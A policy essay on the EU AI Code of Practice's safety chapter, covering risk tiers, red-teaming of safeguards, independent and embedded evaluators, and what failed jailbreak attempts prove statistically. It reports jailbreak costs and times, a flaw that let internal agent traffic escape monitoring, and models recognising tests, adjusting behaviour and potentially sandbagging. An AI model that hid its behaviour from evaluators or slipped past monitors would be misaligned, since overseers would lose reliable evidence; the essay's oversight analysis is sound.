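The company compares its findings with the risk tiers defined in its Framework. A tier is a level of risk, described mainly by what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached, so that the company has considered the next level before any of its models reaches it. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

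"Measurable" still leaves companies a lot of choice. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and applied them to 18 models, with variations in the wording of harmful requests and simulated deployment settings. The models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers used the worst results instead of the average. A difference that large could easily put the same model in a different tier, so a tier means little until the company also says how it will combine the results.

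When it applies the tiers, the company must include a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that tests missed some of the model's capabilities, that better tools or further training will improve the model later, and that attackers will get round the safeguards. It must also take into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

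A model that reaches a tier can still be released if the risks, individually and together, are acceptable with the mitigations that the Framework lists for that tier in place. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they are. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable.

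### Safeguards that hold under attack

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. The company chooses the mitigations. The Code's examples include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users at first.

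What counts as sufficient depends on how the company releases the model. If customers can reach it only through the company's own servers, the main threat is jailbreaking, and the company can run filters, watch for suspicious accounts and fix a weakness within days. If it also sells fine-tuning as a service, it has to defend that service too. A company that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of these defences and can't recall the copies. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data could still help, but the company would need to show that an attacker can't easily put it back.

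The required robustness also depends on how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Commitment 5 aims to keep risks acceptable, so a model that could do little harm without them needs few. Similarly, under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision to release depends on a particular safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the company must test it, including under attack. The testers consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed it, and how likely it is to become less effective.

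The results of the two kinds of testing therefore need to be read together. A successful jailbreak is mostly an embarrassment for the provider if capability tests show that the model is harmless without safeguards. But if the model could seriously help someone make a weapon, only the safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and a successful jailbreak may be a reason not to release the model.

### An invented example

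The company, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented.

A provider plans to offer a new model to the public through a chatbot and an API. Its Framework has several biology tiers, and a model reaches Tier 2 if it scores 60% without safeguards on a private set of expert-written questions. Because its testers may not bring out the model's full ability, the provider applies a ten-point safety margin and places the model in Tier 2 if it scores 50%. The Framework allows public release of a Tier 2 model only with a filter that red-teamers have attacked for four weeks without finding any single technique that works on more than two out of ten requests the filter's developers have never seen.

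The normal version of the model refuses nearly everything and scores 4%, while the helpful-only version scores 54%. A score of 54% would put the model in Tier 1, but the safety margin moves it to Tier 2, so the provider builds a filter that scans questions and answers.

The provider first tries 2,000 known attacks automatically, and 20 of them (1%) get through. In the second week of red-teaming, one tester finds a new technique that works on seven of the ten requests. The 1% figure now hardly matters, because an attacker needs only one technique that works and can reuse it or post it online. The provider can't release the model to the public under its own criterion.

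The obvious response is to retrain the filter to recognise the new technique. The provider would then have to give the red-teamers another full round, because retrying the same technique would show only that it no longer works. Even if the second round found no way past the filter, a larger or luckier team might have found one, which is a general limit of such tests.

The provider could also give access only to vetted laboratories. This would change the scenario, because an anonymous amateur would no longer have an account, though they could still use a stolen one. Or the provider could argue that the seven answers were too vague to help a real attacker. That may be true, and the Code allows this argument, but the provider would be disputing a criterion it wrote itself and would need evidence, for instance from biologists who had graded the answers.

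The provider may be most tempted to raise the Tier 2 line from 60% to 65%, which with the same margin would put the model back in Tier 1. The advance commitment that CSET stressed is meant to prevent this, but Measure 1.3 weakens it by letting signatories update their Frameworks. The provider could therefore move the line, but it would have to explain in a changelog how and why the Framework changed and send the new version to its supervisor, the AI Office, within five business days.

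Suppose the provider retrains the filter and offers the model to vetted laboratories while the red-teamers start again. It must first assess the risks of this limited release and find them acceptable. If it had planned to publish the weights instead, the filter would have been useless, and a score of 54% would have been a strong reason to keep the weights private.

### When lighter testing is enough

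A signatory doesn't have to go through the whole procedure after every change. During development and afterwards, it runs lighter, often automated evaluations at trigger points it has defined in its Framework, such as dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or moments when more people get access. These evaluations don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. If they turn up something worrying, the signatory must look more closely or carry out the full assessment, which is compulsory in any case before the model goes on the market.

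Some models may not have to undergo even the lighter tests. AI Frontiers points out that the Code does not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research, and considers this a crucial gap for loss of control. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap a little by counting some internal use as placing a model on the market, but this doesn't seem to include use purely for research.

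The Code also reduces the burden for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that adds no material risk compared with a safe reference model. The company compares the two models separately for each risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard minor capability improvements that don't materially increase the risk.

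A model can qualify as a reference if it has completed the full procedure with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The second route lets an older model serve as the standard of safety without having gone through the Code's tests, a practical choice because there would otherwise have been nothing to compare new models with at first. A new model that completes the procedure can become the reference for the next one, so several minor improvements could add up, although the company must leave a safety margin in each comparison.

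The exemption can free the company from using outside testers, updating its report every six months and publishing summaries, but the company still needs a Framework, its own assessment and a report that justifies the exemption. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

### The Model Report

Commitment 7 requires a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, or one for several closely related models. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. In the invented example, one such condition might be a jailbreak for the filter appearing on a public forum.

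The report must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers have fully elicited the model. This comparison lets the AI Office see how much the company relies on its safeguards. If the gap between the two risks is large, the evidence from red-teaming has to be good. The company must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations.

For every evaluation relevant to the risks, the report must give the results, explain how the testers ran and scored the evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples show what a test was like but are too few to check its result. In the invented automated test, where 20 attacks out of 2,000 succeeded, five random samples would have a 95% chance of including none of the successes. The Code addresses this by requiring the company to add any individual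 transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which would surely include the red-teamer's successful attack, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random sample.

Elsewhere in the report, the company describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. It must also mention developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new training method that greatly improves capabilities, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

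The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days later, provided that it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require the company to get a licence or wait for a reply, so the AI Office may first see the evidence on the day of the release or three weeks after it.

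The company updates the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a major change in how people use the model, or the arrival of much better test methods. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the company must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month. Some of the material for the report comes from monitoring the model after release. At a July 2026 meeting of signatories, the AI Office explained how data on actual use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

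Commitment 10 requires the company to keep detailed records of the model, the evaluations and the safeguards for at least ten years after release, and to hand them over on request. The company must also be able to show what key decisions it made and why it chose particular methods.

Companies have to publish very little of this. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive information. CSET, which criticises these narrow conditions, is closer to the text than AI Frontiers, which presents publication as a general requirement. Californian law partly fills the gap. As Kodama and Chen explain, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation for developers that don't follow their own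 frameworks. A European reader may therefore learn more about a company's thresholds from what it publishes under Californian law than from what it publishes under the Code.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The procedure depends on tiers that providers write themselves. ALLAI objects that an "acceptable" systemic risk introduces a new category into the AI Act, leaves too much room for interpretation and creates a dangerous sliding scale. The first objection is not very convincing, because a duty only to mitigate risks always leaves some risk, and someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The objection to letting the provider decide is harder to answer, since the provider earns money from releasing the model.

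Other industries set explicit limits on risk. AI Frontiers gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which limits catastrophic accidents to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly contrasts established standards, which use explicit methods to determine how much risk is tolerable, with AI developers, who mostly use capability thresholds instead. These thresholds determine when a company must act, but don't specify how many deaths it would accept or at what probability.

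A regulator could not simply copy the aviation rule. Engineers can use tests and data from millions of flights to estimate how often an aircraft part fails. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and nobody would want to wait for enough attacks to create one. AI Frontiers calls for regulators to set explicit limits eventually, but acknowledges that this is still difficult for many of the risks.

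The argument for the Code's approach is that signatories must justify their tiers as well as announce them. They have to explain in the Framework why staying within the tiers keeps the risks acceptable, and apply that reasoning to the particular model in the Model Report. The AI Office sees both documents, normally without redactions, so a company that set its biology tier far too high would have to defend it in writing to a supervisor that could compare it with competitors' tiers.

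Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, doubts that this is enough. The AI Office can demand documents, but the definitions it uses to enforce the rules come partly from the providers and are hard to compare. Martino Lena adds that nothing compels providers to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. This claim is slightly too strong for signatories, because the Code requires them to keep track of their key decisions and to justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. It does hold for disclosure to the public, which cannot request these justifications.

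The sliding scale that worries ALLAI is most visible in what the industry calls marginal risk. A company that reasons this way considers only how much danger its model adds to what is already available, not how dangerous the model is overall. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that the baseline rises with every release, so the total risk can keep growing while each company truthfully reports that it has added little. Some Frameworks have marginal-risk clauses for cases where a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards.

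That loosely limits the providers' discretion, and the AI Office could set more limits through guidance, without rewriting the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. Guidance on what a biology tier should measure, and how large its safety margin should be, would answer much of the criticism. Until the AI Office issues it, the strictness of the providers' tiers depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject weak justifications.

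## Who outside the company must test the model, and with what access?

If a company's own staff choose the risk tiers and run all the tests, nobody else may notice that a test was too easy. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The Code therefore requires both the signatory's own staff and qualified independent external evaluators to test the model, to the same standards (Appendix 3.5 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues).

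This requirement comes from the Code. The Act leaves the choice between internal and external testers open, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue in its gap analysis that its own red team is enough.

The duty applies separately to each systemic risk. An outside team of biologists can't satisfy it for cyber offence, so a signatory needs either several evaluators or one with several kinds of expertise.

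### The two exceptions

A signatory does not need external evaluators for a given risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

A signatory that cannot find an outside evaluator can still release its model, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, this should mean a wider safety margin. The hypothetical provider in the previous section placed its model in Tier 2 at a score of 50%, ten points below the nominal line of 60%. Without outside biologists, it might widen the margin to 15 points, so a model that scored 47% would also need the Tier 2 safeguards.

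A company could abuse the second exception. An evaluator counts as qualified only if it has suitable information security and has agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The company could offer confidentiality terms that no serious evaluator would accept, then report that it had found no qualified evaluator. The AI Office could object that this was not a real search, but the Code does not explicitly prohibit such terms.

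### Access before release

External evaluators are owed "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", which Appendix 3.4 describes for internal and external teams alike. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. They should also get its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) and, where appropriate, technical data that ordinary users never see:

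- **Logits** are the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. They can show that a forbidden answer was a close second choice.
- **Activations** are the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. Researchers can search them for signs that the model has recognised a test.
- **Gradients** show how small changes would affect the output. With them, a program can search for jailbreaks far more efficiently than by trial and error.

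The evaluators should also receive information such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model gets before a conversation), training data and earlier test results. They need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is.

The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. A public call of 20 business days brings the total to eight weeks, not counting the time needed to choose an evaluator, negotiate a contract and check the backgrounds of people who might gain access to unreleased weights. A company that starts looking for an evaluator when its model is nearly finished will have to delay the release or rely on the second exception.

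Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a company could learn the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave the first decision about access to the signatory. The AI Office can check that decision through the Model Report, in which the signatory must describe what access and resources the evaluators had, and whether and how their input affected the decision to release. Alternatively, the signatory can arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had. This second route seems better, since evaluators who had too little access are more likely to say so than the company that refused it.

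### Access and legal protection after release

Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. Evaluators must have access to the marketed version most capable with respect to the risk in question, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where available. Signatories can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. They must also publish their criteria for selecting applicants. Models that are similarly safe or safer are also exempt from this requirement.

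Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing the evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

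That procedure may not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only where it is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A plausible case would be a jailbreak that works on every dangerous request and that nobody has fixed in six weeks.

The protection seems to cover only evaluators the company has given access to, so a hobbyist who jailbreaks the model from an ordinary account can't rely on it. Appendix 3.5 doesn't repeat the protection for evaluators who test the model before release. Their right to publish depends mainly on their contracts, although under the Code the company should include external reports in the Model Report in a way that lets evaluators keep control over publication.

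### Who counts as qualified and independent?

The Code's definition of "independent external" excludes anyone who depends on the signatory financially, operationally or in management. Evaluators must also reach their conclusions free from the signatory's control. Ownership is easy to check, but it is harder to judge when payment makes an evaluator dependent, because the Code sets no threshold. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a provider can afford to lose the contract, while one that gets 60% may not survive without it.

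The AI Office has started to work out how to assess external evaluators. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission selected participants for their experience in testing general-purpose models or their work on how to govern such tests. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations attended the online workshop on 15 July, where the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on both qualifications and independence.

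Participants reacted mostly positively, but they raised concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring, and suggested how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office replied during the meeting and in a written report published on 21 October, which gives its current views and says they may change.

The scores could matter a lot even if they are not formally binding, because signatories accept that the Code must be interpreted according to the AI Office's guidance on the Act. A company would struggle to claim that no qualified evaluator exists if several with high scores had responded to its call for evaluators.

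Even with a score, the signatory would still select its own evaluators under the Code and could prefer one that has been lenient in the past. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises reliance on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes an independent body for accreditation and funding.

Another concern is the evaluators' ties to one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds overlapping personnel, ties to industry and a common dependence on money from the effective altruism movement among the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator, and the head of the standards organisation Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

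Most of these ties would not breach the Code's definition, which concerns dependence on the signatory. A charity that funds two evaluators doesn't give OpenAI power over either. But evaluators with the same funders and similar training may look for the same dangers and miss the same ones, so a second evaluator from this circle adds less than would be expected from a separate organisation. The AI Office could reduce the problem by asking signatories to vary the evaluators they use.

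### Testing from inside the company

Most outside tests examine a model that is nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the monitoring and controls around the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

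Embedded evaluation is a response to these problems. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for an online workshop in January 2027, defines it as giving qualified outsiders extended, employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office wants advice on how much access to give, how long evaluators should stay, how to resolve disputes about scope, and on what grounds a provider may redact a report. It also asks whether evaluators need a public grade for this work and who should award it.

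The first of the call's three example proposals is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), published by the research centre GovAI. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would start with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned with their developers' intentions. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give reasons for any refusal. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if other channels failed.

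The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, focuses on the terms between evaluators and AI companies. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with AI companies, and no payment that depends on their findings. They should also be able to speak with staff one-to-one and report directly to the board. The letter also calls for funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report. The Code does not provide such arrangements.

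The third proposal, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is narrower. It covers scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue unintended goals. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of a general review. But a developer could leave out the claims it is least sure of, so evaluators need some say in what gets tested.

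### What companies allowed in 2026

Companies' own policies are less strict than the Code. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they use external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes third-party assessment as a tool for its members to use "where appropriate".

In most outside tests before release, developers have given evaluators a saved version of the model through an API. Anthropic and OpenAI reported such tests in 2026, and METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, worked with versions that had few or no safeguards. These versions meet one important requirement of Appendix 3.4. However, an ordinary API doesn't provide activations or gradients, so a signatory that offers nothing more should be able to explain why its evaluators didn't need them.

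The embedded assessments gave assessors deeper access to the companies but covered fewer of the risks listed in the Code. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the next two.

| Evaluator and company | Announced or carried out | Time and staff | Subject |
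|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Six days on site | How agents behaved when they broke into another company's systems |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | November 2026 | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
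| Transluce at OpenAI | November 2026 | Six weeks on site | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

The first two were shorter than the 20 business days in the Code, though neither was an ordinary model evaluation. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The November projects are much longer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists METR, which will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models.

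In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also points out that the pilots do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

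Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Readers will therefore at least know where evidence is missing, which many confidential audits do not tell them.

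None of this amounts to full compliance with Appendix 3.5. Apollo's work could count as evidence about loss of control if it concerns the model that OpenAI releases. OpenAI would still need outside evaluators for other risks, including biological weapons and cyber offence.

### Do the benefits justify a requirement?

The best evidence for outside testing is METR's three weeks at Anthropic, in which one person found several vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the traffic of internal agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR said this was very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's own staff might have found the same flaw with another three weeks of work, so the case doesn't prove that independence made the difference, but it does show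 that testing through an API would probably have missed the flaw.

Security is a reasonable objection, because every person with deep access gives a thief another possible way in. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding can reduce this risk compared with remote access, since evaluators use the company's devices in a supervised room and no login details are sent over the internet. European banking inspectors already work in lockable offices with read-only access. This argument is convincing for tests that need activations or weights, but less so for an ordinary API test of a model that will soon be public, where there is less to steal.

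Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators can't forget a training method they have seen. A cooling-off period before evaluators may join a competitor would help, and the United States imposes a one-year restriction on some senior bank examiners. Companies also worry that a court could force evaluators to hand over their findings, as happened with a security consultant's report on a breach at the bank Capital One. That worry partly supports making outside testing mandatory, because under a voluntary system the companies that allow testing take on legal risks that others avoid.

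The supply of evaluators is a more serious limit. If ten providers each carried out two full assessments a year, with an outside evaluation of each of the four compulsory risks, they would need 80 evaluations. At four weeks each, that is 320 weeks of work, enough to occupy about seven teams all year. The field sent 19 organisations to the AI Office's workshop, but it could still lack suitable teams when they are needed, because a biology team can't take over a cyber evaluation, releases often come close together, and some of the 19 may write about evaluations more than they run them. Permanent embedding would need far more people. Teams the size of Apollo's at all ten providers would take 60 specialists off other work, including the pre-release tests that the Code already requires.

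The AI Office must therefore decide how strict its scoring system should be about independence. Strict rules would exclude some of the few organisations that can do the work, and more signatories could then use the second exception. Loose rules would make it easy for companies to find an evaluator, but might create the kind of badly designed system that *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns could protect AI companies more than people. It would make sense to start with moderate requirements and publish a date for tightening them, so that new evaluators have a reason to enter the field.

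## Can the required tests show that a safeguard is robust?

Testers need only one successful attack to show that a safeguard is weak, but showing that it is robust is much harder, even if they are independent and have all the access the Code promises them. If every attack fails, the test mainly shows that the safeguard resists the attacks they tried. How well that result predicts resistance to future attackers depends on how many attacks the testers tried, how varied those attacks were, and whether the model behaved as it would have outside the test.

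### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack a model 3,000 times and fail every time. The chance of success per attempt could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent of each other, the probability that all 3,000 fail is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

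(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. If the true rate were above 0.1%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. At that rate, someone with 1,000 tries succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

This is the worst case consistent with the test results, and the true rate could be far lower. But to rule out a 1% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

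The calculation also understates the risk, because the attempts in a real test are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 techniques with 100 variations each, and that a technique either works on this model or doesn't. The testers then have 30 independent observations instead of 3,000, and the upper bound on the share of techniques that work rises to nearly 10%. An attacker with ten new techniques would again have up to a 63% chance that at least one works.

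Even this assumes that attackers pick their techniques from the same pool as the testers. Real attackers look at how a model responded to a failed attempt, change whatever seems to have caused the failure, and drop approaches that don't work. Their chance of success can therefore rise as they go along. They also tell each other what works. The 0.1% applies to someone who repeats the testers' procedure. However many test attacks fail, they can't show how often a kind of attack that none of the testers thought of would succeed.

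### How much work a successful attack takes

Some testers therefore measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The most extensive public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

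The time experts needed to break safeguards rose sharply in one area, requests related to biological misuse. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

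Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other purposes. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

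The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. Jailbreaking did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

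The seven-hour figure is for biology and the later ones are for cyber, so they don't form a single trend. Cyber safeguards were generally weaker than biology safeguards in 2025, so six hours may well be an improvement. Still, skilled people were breaking the safeguards on new flagship models in less than a working day.

The research non-profit FAR.AI measured effort in money instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated toolkit that combines the building blocks of known jailbreaks into a very large number of attacks. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack with the toolkit.

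| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The figures are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and warns that a good result is "not a certificate of safety".

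GPT-5.6 shows why that warning matters. AISI's experts repeatedly broke its safeguards before launch, whereas FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fixes may explain some of the difference, but skilled people also find weaknesses that a toolkit of known techniques misses. A provider that reported only an automated test like this one could give the AI Office too favourable a picture, even if everything it reported was true.

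The low figures are stronger evidence than the high ones. FAR.AI found that every weakness involved a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A signatory whose model can be broken for $58 would struggle to describe its safeguards as state of the art.

How much robustness is enough depends on the attacker, so the hours or dollars needed to break a safeguard can't settle the question alone. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may deter a lone amateur, unless someone else posts the jailbreak online, but a well-funded group can easily put in that time.

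### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a separate filter processes a text the same way whether a tester or a criminal wrote it. The model might refuse more firmly than usual, hide an ability, or avoid misbehaviour it would otherwise show. The problem is greatest for loss of control, where testers want to know how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

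In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

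Models have since become more likely to suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) describes how Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

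A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion makes a difference by reviewing transcripts of automated audits with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the changes in those choices. The objection is fair, because a model that only words its answer differently in 43% of audits is much less worrying than one that behaves well only because it is being audited.

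Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 test runs, but its written reasoning mentions a possible test in 96% of them. If its behaviour in those runs reveals nothing about how it behaves elsewhere, only 120 runs count, and by the earlier arithmetic the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. That assumption is pessimistic, but even 120 may be too many, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers who examined the internals of an earlier version of Mythos found that it sometimes recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

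That written reasoning may also become less useful in general. AISI found that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could also plan to underperform without writing the plan down.

Apollo Research (2026) connects test awareness to the Code's requirements for scientific rigour and a safety margin, and to its rule that signatories must minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. Requiring them to minimise the risk is realistic, since nobody can yet eliminate it.

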